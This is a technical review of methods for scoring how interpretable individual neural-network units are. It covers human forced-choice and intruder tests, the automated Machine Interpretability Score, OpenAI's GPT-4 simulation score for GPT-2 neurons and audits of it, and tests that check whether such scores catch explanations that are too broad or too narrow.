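Scores dropped sharply between the easy and medium versions and kept falling as the test got harder. With synthesised reference images, people already scored close to 0.5 on the medium version. A unit's score on the easy version was also a poor predictor of how much its score would drop, so the units that scored highest on that version weren't reliably the ones that people understood best.

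Suppose the 200 images that activate a unit most strongly all show snakes, but only 10% of the images near the 99th percentile of its activation do, and the rest have nothing recognisable in common. People would score 1.0 on the easy version. On the medium version they would recognise the snakes and guess on everything else, for a score of 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55. A unit can therefore score highly on the easy version because its strongest examples look alike, regardless of what else activates it.

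The harder versions would be unfair to a unit that had a separate mode of behaviour at the top of its range, because the references would illustrate one mode and the test images another. Zimmermann and colleagues found no such mode in the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units, which showed a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate bump at the end. This is only partial evidence, since two unrelated concepts whose activations overlap can also produce a single peak. A better reason to be lenient about a low score on the hard version is that it can reflect the limits of the participants as well as those of the unit. For example, a snake half hidden in grass may activate a good snake unit weakly, and people may miss it too.

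The task is also a weak test of whether a unit has only one meaning. For the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars, the nine reference images would probably include both, so a new picture of either would be easy to match. People can even succeed without learning anything about what excites the unit, by noticing what the nine weakly activating images have in common and ruling out the test image that resembles them.

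### Replacing people with image similarity

Testing people is expensive. The 2023 experiment cost about $12,000, and covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would have cost about $25,000. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues had a program answer the same questions by choosing the test image that most resembled one of the reference images. It predicted human answers moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet-50 and poorly in the later ones. Like people, it did worse as the test images became less extreme.

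Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) improved on this in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. They measured resemblance with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images are. For the strongly activating test image, let Δ₊ be its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Let Δ₋ be the same difference for the weakly activating test image. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

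p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. The constant α sets how quickly the probability rises, and they chose it using 5% of the units that people had scored. The Machine Interpretability Score, or MIS, is the average of p over 20 trials.

The MIS correlates with human scores at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. Because each human score rests on only about 30 answers, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82 on individual units. To test the MIS on new units, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 untested units with the highest MIS in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, averaging 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, averaging about 0.6. They then ran the forced-choice task with 236 people, and the human scores were close to the predicted ones.

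The formula uses only the images at the two ends of a unit's range. Since it predicts people's scores almost as well as the noise allows, people are probably solving the easy task by visual resemblance. The MIS is therefore a good substitute for the easy task, but it misses whatever that task misses. Every model averaged about 0.8 or higher on the easy version, but none averaged above about 0.8 when Zimmermann and colleagues computed a harder version with test images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

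### What the automated score found

Without human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Doing this with people would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' averages on the easy version ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. Models that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. The 2023 experiment had found no such relationship for natural images, but its nine models were too few to rule out a correlation of that size. Colin and Goetschalckx also found no correlation with performance, but they tested only six models.

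Much of the difference between models came from their worst units. In the models whose units varied most, a separate group of units scored barely above 0.5, while the rest scored about as well as units in other models. An average can therefore make a whole model look slightly less interpretable when a minority of its units are nearly uninterpretable.

Units in deeper layers scored higher on average, although scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose through most of the rest and dropped again in the last tenth. Units in wider layers also scored higher, as one would expect if extra width reduces superposition. Both trends are weaker across individual layers than in the headline figures. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between score and depth is 0.85 after averaging the layers into 30 groups, but about 0.4 without the grouping. The correlation between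 score and width falls from 0.94 to about 0.25.

Human scores don't automatically favor sparse units, unlike CCMAS, the selectivity index that compares average activations. In the 2023 experiment, a channel's human score was only weakly related to how often the channel was inactive, whether the researchers counted positions within images or whole images. This makes sense because the forced-choice task always starts from the extremes of a unit's activation, and a unit that fires on a thousandth of all images has 200 strongest images, just like one that fires on half of them.

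Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one ResNet-50 layer raised the MIS. The layer's units averaged 0.854, and SAEs with ten times as many latents as the layer has units reached up to 0.922. Making the SAE sparser raised the score from 0.892 with 233 latents active on each input to 0.916 with 99, but the score hardly changed between 99 and 35. In a GoogLeNet layer that already averaged 0.912, SAEs brought little benefit. These gains are small compared with those reported for language models, perhaps partly because the easy test leaves little room for improvement above 0.9.

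The score also changes during training. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average MIS started above chance before any training, rose to about 0.93 after the first pass over the data, and then declined over the remaining 99. Ranadive and colleagues saw class selectivity rise and fall on a similar schedule in most of a 50-layer network. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If they are right, the MIS partly measures simplicity. A unit that detects blue would score higher than one that detects a subtle arrangement of parts, even if each responded to exactly one thing.

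Zimmermann and colleagues built the MIS partly so that people could train models to score well on it, but they warn that this could produce models that score well and remain hard for people to understand. Under the formula, a network could improve its score by grouping its few hundred strongest images by colour.

### Rating neurons and latents in a language model

Bricken and colleagues used human ratings to test whether the latents of their SAE were easier to understand than the neurons of the small language model they trained it on. They wrote that they trusted no measure more than human judgement. One author scored the units without being told whether each was a neuron or a latent. For each unit, he looked at text that activated it and at the tokens it made the model more likely to predict next, formed an interpretation, and rated it.

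| What the annotator rated | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, whether the unit affects them to a clearly different degree | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The highest possible total is 14, because the single point in the fourth row is available only when some tokens don't fit.

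Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one sees only their strongest examples, which was a weakness in earlier work. To correct it, Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 evenly spaced levels and drew examples from all of them. The annotator scored each level separately against the overall interpretation, for a total of 412 levels from 162 neurons and latents. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents. A score of 0 means that he couldn't form any hypothesis about what the unit represented, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Higher levels fitted the interpretations better than lower ones.

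Generous scoring can't easily explain the gap between 0 and 12, since the same person applied the same rubric to both groups. The blinding may have been imperfect, because a neuron that fires on a jumble of text looks different from a typical latent, but the experiment was meant to detect that difference. The absolute figure of 12 deserves more caution. It comes from a single annotator, who rated how well his interpretation fitted the same kind of evidence he had used to form it, whereas the forced-choice task tests people on new images. The analysis also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, or 11%, because they never fired on 100 million examples or fired on fewer than one in a million and behaved unusually.

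Evenly spaced levels also give strong activations more weight than their share of the latent's firings would. Suppose a latent fits its label only in the upper half of its range, and 95% of its firings are in the lower half. About half the examples would fit the label with evenly spaced levels, compared with 5% in a random sample of the latent's firings. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of Anthropic's later work on SAEs, argues that Anthropic's label "Golden Gate Bridge" for a latent in a Claude model fits only at very high activations, which make up less than 10% of the latent's firings. That figure is an estimate by eye from a graph.

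Both ways of sampling are valid. Weak activations are more common, but each one adds less to the reconstruction, so someone who cares about a latent's main contribution has a reason to give the strong ones more weight.

### Finding the intruder

Rating an interpretation requires somebody to write or at least form one, and a bad score could mean that the unit is obscure or that the interpretation was poor. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by showing people five passages of 32 tokens each and asking them to find the odd one out. Four passages activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. They highlight the activating tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. Someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

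The test ranks the latent's firings by strength and splits them into tenths. All four activating passages come from the same tenth, and the test repeats this for different tenths. Because each tenth contains the same number of firings, ordinary activations count for more than they do with Bricken and colleagues' evenly spaced levels.

The two authors took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Their average accuracy was 65%, rising to 78% for the strongest firings. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Corrected for guessing as before, 65% accuracy means recognising the intruder in about 56% of trials. Accuracy was lower for weak firings but still well above chance, whereas it collapsed in the harder image tests. The two tests aren't equivalent, though, because the examples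 in the intruder test get weaker together, while the image test required people to connect a weak test image to extreme references.

Paulo and Belrose also gave the test to language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. On a smaller set of 40 latents, with only three to five trials each, the two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's, so it agreed with one rater about as well as the two raters agreed with each other. The raters wrote the paper together, however, and may agree more than other people would. People generally scored higher than Claude, which Paulo and Belrose take as a reassuring sign that language models aren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

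The choice of language model matters, since Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller one, averaged only 27%. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs little compute, resembles the MIS and compares passages by similarity alone. Its correlation with human scores was just 0.48. Two passages can be about quite different things and still share the one token that activates the latent, and comparing whole passages mostly misses this.

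A variant of the test checks whether a latent means the same thing at different strengths. All five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different tenth of its activation range, and the model has to pick it out. If a latent simply marked the presence of one concept, its strong and weak examples would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% when four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, but about 13% when one strong passage was mixed with four weak ones. Perhaps the strong passage looked the most typical, so the model picked a weak one instead. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

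A high intruder score also doesn't show that a latent has only one meaning. Suppose a latent has two unrelated meanings, equally common and both easy to recognise. In half of the trials, the four activating passages all share one meaning or split two and two, so the evaluator can identify the intruder as the only passage that matches no other. In the other half, they split three and one, so two passages match no other and the evaluator has to guess between them. The expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, above the human average of 65%. With three such meanings, it would be about 56%.

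### Human judgement as a gold standard

Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard for interpretability, and consider a language model's scores valid only to the extent that they match people's. Zimmermann and colleagues, who collected far more human data, write that the field has no clear gold standard yet. Both can be right, depending on what the standard is for. If "interpretable" means that people can understand a unit, then an automated score fails when it disagrees with people's understanding. But any particular set of human answers is still a noisy measurement that depends on how the test was designed. People understood the same ResNet-50 units well or badly depending on whether the test images came from the extremes or the 99th percentile, and researchers who rely on human judgement still have to choose which version to use.

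In user studies for *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), computed measures were often better than human participants' judgements of how clear, similar or mixed a set of example images was. Participants may be tired or may not know the concept. Asking several people for descriptions and checking whether they agree can partly address this. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used this approach, having four people and two AI models describe synthesised images for 100 SAE latents and rate their clarity from 1 to 4.

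The Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that judging latents by whether their activations have an explanation assumes that good latents are monosemantic, which doesn't follow from superposition. If a network uses a direction for different purposes in different contexts, a low score may describe the network correctly.

These tests mostly show that a person can tell what a unit responds to. They are much weaker evidence that a description is accurate over all inputs. The forced-choice and intruder tests don't produce a description at all, and Bricken and colleagues' annotator worked from examples selected by activation. None of the three involves a systematic search for inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the unit, so none measures the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit (precision, when the explanation is treated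 as a prediction). If a latent fired on "kg" and "km" but not on any other unit of measurement, raters would see a clear theme and find the intruder easily, because the intruder is almost never a passage about litres. A fairer test would include such near misses.

The three tests give even less evidence about whether the network uses the unit as described. Up to three of the 14 points in Bricken and colleagues' rubric depend on which tokens the unit makes more likely, but the other two tests cover only what activates a unit. A further test would be to replace a latent's true activations with the ones that a person or a language model predicts for it. If people understood the latents, the network should then perform almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose had tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

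## OpenAI's correlation score for GPT-2 neurons

Studies with human raters cover a few hundred units at a time, but language models have far more. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and at five minutes per neuron, a person working full time would need almost 13 years to describe them all. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to write the explanations and score them. Other researchers soon adopted the scoring method for their own units.

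### Explain, simulate, compare

The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which tested changes to the method. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 five of the excerpts that activated the neuron most, as a list of tokens with their activations. GPT-4 replied with a short explanation, such as "years, specifically four-digit years".

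They then gave GPT-4 the explanation and some new excerpts without the activations, and asked it to simulate the neuron. For each token, GPT-4 assigned a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the simulated activation was the probability-weighted average of these numbers.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated and real activations:

ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

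where aᵢ is the neuron's real activation on token *i*, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Doubling every simulated activation leaves the score unchanged, so GPT-4 only has to get the relative sizes right. The square of the score is the share of the variance in the real activations that the simulation accounts for, once someone has rescaled it as well as possible. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 64% of the variance.

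### Strong excerpts and random ones

The score depends on the excerpts for which GPT-4 simulates the neuron's activations. Bills and colleagues mostly used top-and-random sampling, with five excerpts that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones, for a total of 640 tokens. They also reported random-only scores.

In their university seminar notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give two reasons for including strong excerpts. First, neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 640 tokens has only a 6% chance of including one that activates it. Without such a token, all the real activations are zero and the correlation is undefined. Second, a polysemantic neuron may not have a simple explanation. Bills and colleagues wanted to know how well their method would work if someone solved polysemanticity, and a neuron's strongest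 excerpts are more likely to share a single meaning.

The choice of excerpts makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to years and weakly to cooking terms. GPT-4 is given only the excerpts that activate the neuron most, so it writes the explanation "years". Half of the excerpts used for scoring are also about years, and cooking terms affect the score only if they appear in the other half. The neuron can therefore get a high score even though the explanation leaves out cooking terms.

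### Most neurons scored poorly

OpenAI said in its announcement of the same title that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons initially scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. An Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, notes that the explanations captured more than half of the variance, which requires a score of about 0.71, for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%). The average top-and-random score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores fell in later layers, and fell sharply when the team applied the method to larger models. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting.

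A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is uninterpretable, because GPT-4 may have written a bad explanation or simulated a good one badly. Lee and colleagues tested the first possibility by changing only how they presented the excerpts. Instead of putting a number after every token, they showed the plain text followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron most. The change raised the average score of randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when the weaker model GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, but made no significant difference when GPT-4 wrote them.

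They also rated explanations themselves, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. For neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35, they gave GPT-4's explanations an average of about 4.4 out of 5. But when a version of GPT-3.5 simulated neurons chosen by the same cut-off, the average correlation was only about 0.23. Some of the drop from 0.35 comes from the weaker simulator, and some would happen anyway, because neurons picked for high scores on a noisy test tend to score lower when retested. The contrast with the human ratings is still large. A person can judge "years" to be a good description of a neuron without being able to predict its activation on each of 640 tokens.

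### The ablation check and the stated limits

Bills and colleagues didn't regard correlation as the ideal score. They preferred to replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running, and see how much its predictions changed. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simplified notation is

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the average difference between GPT-2's normal next-token probabilities and its probabilities with the simulated activations in place. D(average) is the same difference when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. The score is 1 if the simulation leaves GPT-2's output unchanged, and 0 if it does no better than the average activation. Calculating this score for every neuron would have taken too much compute, but Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed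 that people tended to prefer explanations with higher scores.

The ablation score is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much a neuron matters. If fixing a neuron at its average changes the output by 0.1 and replacing its activations with simulated ones changes it by 0.02, the score is 0.8. The score is also 0.8 if the two changes are 0.001 and 0.0002, even though the neuron then has almost no effect on the output. A high ablation score therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 relies on the neuron, or that it uses the neuron for the concept in the explanation.

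OpenAI acknowledged that a short phrase can't describe a neuron with complicated behaviour, and that some neurons may represent concepts people have no words for. It also acknowledged that the explanations cover what activates a neuron but not its effects. A neuron that fires on full stops might be helping GPT-2 to capitalise the next word or to count sentences, and the explanation would be the same. Because the score measures a correlation on ordinary text, a high-scoring explanation could also fail badly on unusual text.

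### A few strong tokens can decide the score

Correlation depends on squared distances from the average, so a few strong activations can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose 2 of 100 tokens activate a neuron at 10, 20 activate it at 1, and 78 leave it at 0. The average activation is 0.4. The two strong tokens each contribute (10 − 0.4)² ≈ 92 to the total squared distance of 204, so together they account for 90% of it.

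If an explanation covers only the two strong tokens, and the simulator predicts 1 for those and 0 for the rest, the score is 0.192/(1.428 × 0.14) ≈ 0.96, where 0.192 is the covariance and the other two numbers are the standard deviations. But the explanation covers two of the 22 tokens on which the neuron fires, a recall of 9%. The table compares this explanation with others of the same neuron. In each case, the simulator predicts the same activation for every token that the explanation covers.

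| Tokens that the explanation covers | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 2 strong ones | 100% | 9% | 0.96 |
| All 22 that activate the neuron | 100% | 100% | 0.53 |
| The 20 weak ones | 100% | 91% | 0.21 |
| The 2 strong ones and 2 that leave it silent | 50% | 9% | 0.66 |

The second explanation says exactly when the neuron fires, but it scores far below the first because it doesn't say how strongly. There is a case for giving strong activations more weight, as with the evenly spaced levels in Bricken and colleagues' ratings, but a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that the explanation describes nearly all of the neuron's behaviour.

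In the last row, two wrong predictions lower the score from 0.96 to 0.66. Correlation therefore penalises an explanation that is too broad, as long as the sample includes tokens on which the explanation is wrong.

### Testing the best explanations on chosen inputs

Huang and colleagues tested whether high-scoring explanations were accurate. They randomly chose 300 of the about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and looked for two kinds of error. To find false predictions, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit an explanation and write a sentence containing each one. They then checked whether the neuron fired. To find firings that the explanation missed, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit. They checked these test sets by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong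 and ambiguous ones.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neuron did not activate on about a third of the examples that should have activated it, and about half of the examples that did activate it did not match the explanation. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was zero, so GPT-4's explanations did contain real information.

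One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but it fired on days that followed the word "on" and not on other days. It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it fired about as strongly when the researchers replaced words like "minor" and "trivial" with "major" and "momentous". The researchers inspected 100 explanations with missed firings, and at least six involved opposites in this way. Most of the missed firings formed a coherent concept unrelated to the explanation, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

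Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and OpenAI's score was −0.1, so the score didn't help identify the most accurate explanations. That figure only covers neurons that scored between 0.8 and 1, so explanations scoring 0.8 may still be generally more accurate than those scoring 0.2. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, which makes their test strict about weak activations. Weak activations hardly affect the correlation score, so this choice explains some of the disagreement between the two measures.

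Sampling explains much of the rest. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If half of the test inputs for the explanation contain "2000" and half "2001", its precision is 50%. OpenAI's score would reveal the mistake only if "2001" appeared in the sample. If a share *n* of all texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

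1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%, and an even chance would require about 690 random texts. The true odds are slightly higher, because the five strong excerpts all mention the year 2000 and such texts are more likely than others to mention 2001. But for most concepts, a sample of ten texts will rarely expose an explanation that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues later found that many common scores stay the same even after massive changes to the concept labels.

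### Swapping activations between sentences

Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 uses neurons in the way the explanations suggest. They did this by swapping in activations from another sentence, as in their example about the year after 2002. They chose six common kinds of concept, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and wrote two tasks for each that GPT-2 could do perfectly. One of the location tasks was to complete "The capital of Canada is", and a successful swap would make GPT-2 name another country's capital.

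For each task, they ranked the neurons in a layer by the score of the relevant explanation and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks, this worked no better than swapping the same number of random neurons. It beat random choice only for numbers, and even there it did much worse than a third method, which picked neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept in the test sentences. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons by that method produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

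The third method had an advantage because it used activations from the test sentences themselves. But its success means that the layer contained a subset of neurons that strongly influenced the answer, and that GPT-4's explanations were a poor guide to which neurons these were. The neurons themselves were also part of the problem. Huang and colleagues never found a task in which swapping a single neuron changed GPT-2's answer in the expected way, so even a perfect explanation of one neuron might have failed this test.

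Another of their experiments also suggests that information about a concept is spread across many neurons. They trained a simple classifier to use the activations of one or more neurons to detect the concept described in an explanation. With one neuron, F1 was 0.60 for the neuron that GPT-4 had explained and 0.29 for a random one. With 16 neurons, F1 was 0.73 for the neurons with the most similar explanations and 0.69 for random ones.

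These results are compatible with OpenAI's ablation check. Bills and colleagues tested whether simulated activations could replace real ones on ordinary text, and a neuron can pass that test even if its effect is tiny. Huang and colleagues tested whether changing the neurons changes the model's answer, which requires a large effect of the right kind.

### Comparing latents with other units

If neurons are the wrong units, the same score can help researchers look for better ones. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain each one and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction to raise its correlation with the simulation. After many rounds, the directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons that the original method had explained. We would expect this result if superposition were true, but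 it's weak evidence for superposition because the search directly optimized the score.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide a fairer comparison, since their training doesn't involve the score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained them on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They mainly studied its residual stream, a list of 512 numbers per token that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each unit, and GPT-3.5 used it to simulate the unit's activations. The scoring used five excerpts that activated the unit strongly and five random ones.

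Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 latents per layer with the individual numbers in the residual stream, with random directions, and with directions from two older statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is least like a bell curve. In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than all of these. By layer 4 they were level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. The researchers suggest that late latents may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

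The scores varied a lot even in the early layers. In layer 1, the first five latents in the dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 had the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", and the one that scored −0.11 had "actions performed by a subject or object".

The individual numbers in the residual stream aren't neurons in the usual sense, so Cunningham and colleagues also trained SAEs on the model's ordinary neurons. Many latents again scored higher than the neurons, but many others never fired. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half were active enough to score. The comparison therefore excludes the latents that failed, but almost no neurons.

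#### Checks on the comparison

The five strong excerpts may have made the task too easy, so Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring with only random excerpts. All the scores dropped sharply, but the latents still scored higher than the other units, especially in the early layers. They think this version understates the latents' advantage because latents fire less often than the other units, so a random sample contains fewer of their strong activations.

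Most of the SAE's advantage over PCA and ICA comes from the directions it finds. A PCA direction has a positive activation on every input on one side of a plane through the origin, which is about half of the space. An SAE first subtracts a threshold, so a latent is active only on inputs that lie far enough along its direction. This threshold alone might have made latents easier to explain, by removing weak and messy activations. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues gave PCA and ICA a similar advantage. On each token, they kept only as many of the most active directions as the SAE had active latents on average, and set the rest to zero. This closed only a small fraction of the gap.

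Cunningham and colleagues also checked which statistical properties go with a high score. The score had almost no relationship with a unit's average activation or variance. It had a weak positive correlation, roughly 0.2, with skew and kurtosis, which are high for units that are usually quiet and occasionally very active. They take this as evidence that real features are distributed this way, since interference from many overlapping features should look like a bell curve. The scoring method may also contribute to this relationship, because rare strong activations dominate a correlation. The relationship is too weak to explain why the latents score higher.

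Cunningham and colleagues also skipped any unit whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 excerpts they collected, so the averages exclude the rarest latents. The average score doesn't reflect how much of the model a dictionary covers. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

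### The length of the excerpts

Different sampling rules gave the same ranking for Pythia-70M, but they don't always agree. In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) built CRATE, a language model about the size of a small GPT-2 whose layers push activations towards sparsity. They call it a white-box model because they derived its layers from an explicit mathematical objective. They scored its neurons and those of similar GPT-2 models with top-and-random excerpts, with random-only excerpts, and with a version of the score that Bricken and colleagues had adapted for sparse units, which uses much shorter excerpts. The table gives the average correlations, multiplied by 100.

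| Model | Top-and-random | Random-only | Short excerpts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRATE, 6 layers | 8.0 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| GPT-2, 6 layers | 5.4 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| CRATE, 12 layers | 6.8 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 6.3 | 2.7 | 8.7 |

With 12 layers, CRATE scores 92% higher than GPT-2 under random-only sampling and 3% higher with short excerpts. Bai and Ma attribute this difference to random excerpts containing mostly irrelevant tokens, which favours neurons that don't activate on them. However, all the scores are low, and with one layer GPT-2 did better than CRATE under every rule.

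The choice mattered even more for SAEs, which Bai and Ma trained on the models with one to three layers. With short excerpts, SAEs raised the average score by 38.1 points for GPT-2 and 34.8 for CRATE. Under top-and-random sampling, they raised it by 6.5 points for GPT-2 and lowered it by 10.2 for CRATE. SAEs therefore appear to make CRATE much easier to interpret under the first rule but harder under the second.

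Bai and Ma attribute this to sparsity, since the latents were inactive nearly 99% of the time. They describe the short-excerpt score as biased towards sparse activations. A made-up example shows how excerpt length can have this effect. Suppose a latent fires on one token in each of five strong excerpts and on none in five random ones. The simulator finds all five tokens but also wrongly marks 2% of the others. With excerpts of 64 tokens, it makes about 13 false predictions, and the correlation is 0.53. With the same latent, explanation and error rate but excerpts of eight tokens, it makes one or two false predictions, and the correlation is 0.87.

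### What replaced simulation

Researchers kept using simulation for a while as they moved from neurons to latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions that Anthropic took a similar approach to the latents of a Claude model. But simulation requires a prediction for every token, which becomes expensive for dictionaries with millions of latents. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that scoring a million latents this way would cost $4,700 with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model at the time. Two newer methods, detection and fuzzing, would cost about $125, because the model only has to identify which passages activate the latent (detection) or which have the right tokens highlighted (fuzzing). These methods have largely replaced simulation, and their average score had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores. OpenAI's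 prompt for writing explanations has stayed in use longer than its score. In 2025, the *oai_token-act-pair* page on Neuronpedia, a website where people browse units and their explanations, still offered the prompt with newer models.

The newer methods test passages from a unit's whole range of activation, so the strongest examples have less influence. But explanations that are too broad remain hard to catch. EleutherAI describes a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every firing, so its recall is perfect, but its precision is low because "stop" often appears elsewhere. Random passages that don't activate the latent will rarely contain "stop", so detection and fuzzing can miss this mistake, as simulation did. EleutherAI suggested choosing non-activating passages that activate latents with similar directions, because these are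 more likely to include near misses.

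## Adding and removing concept labels to test eighteen scores

OpenAI's score gave high marks to explanations that were too broad, and Huang and colleagues found this only by applying a second score. Anyone choosing a score needs to know beforehand which mistakes it can miss. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tested the scores themselves. They took explanations that fitted their units, made them worse by adding or removing concept labels, and checked whether each of 18 scores fell, a test that only five passed.

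### Nineteen evaluations as two lists

The tests apply to any score that compares a unit's list of activations with the list of concept labels. Oikarinen and colleagues expressed 19 published evaluations in this form, some only approximately. The evaluations differ in the formula that compares the lists, the source of the concept list, the set of inputs, and whether each input is an image, a pixel or a token.

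| Evaluation | Source of the concept list | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues' crowd workers | People | Recall |
| Network Dissection | Pixel labels | Intersection over union (IoU) |
| Zimmermann and colleagues' forced choice | People comparing a new image with reference images | Close to AUC |
| OpenAI's simulation | A language model | Correlation on top-and-random excerpts |
| Huang and colleagues' audit of OpenAI's explanations | Generated sentences and a language model | F1 |

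AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the concept list has a higher value for a random input that activates the unit than for a random input that doesn't, with ties counting as half.

The framework leaves out evaluations that compare an explanation with a "correct" one written by a person. Oikarinen and colleagues consider these evaluations unreliable because a unit may have no single correct description if it is polysemantic or responds to a visual pattern that has no name.

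### A unit that fires on pets

Suppose the inputs are six photographs, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires on the first three, so the correct explanation is "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues compare "pet" with three worse explanations.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
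| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because all three photographs that activate the unit show animals, so recall can't separate the correct explanation, "pet", from one that is too broad. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because the unit fires on every dog and every cat, so precision can't rule out explanations that are too narrow. IoU avoids both problems because it is 1 only for "pet".

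### Spoiling a correct explanation

The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with a probability of one half. If the concept is "dog", about half the dog photographs lose their label, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra-labels test gives the label to random other inputs until about twice as many have it, as if the explanation were too broad. Both changes make the explanation worse, so a sound score has to fall. Oikarinen and colleagues required the score to fall by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.

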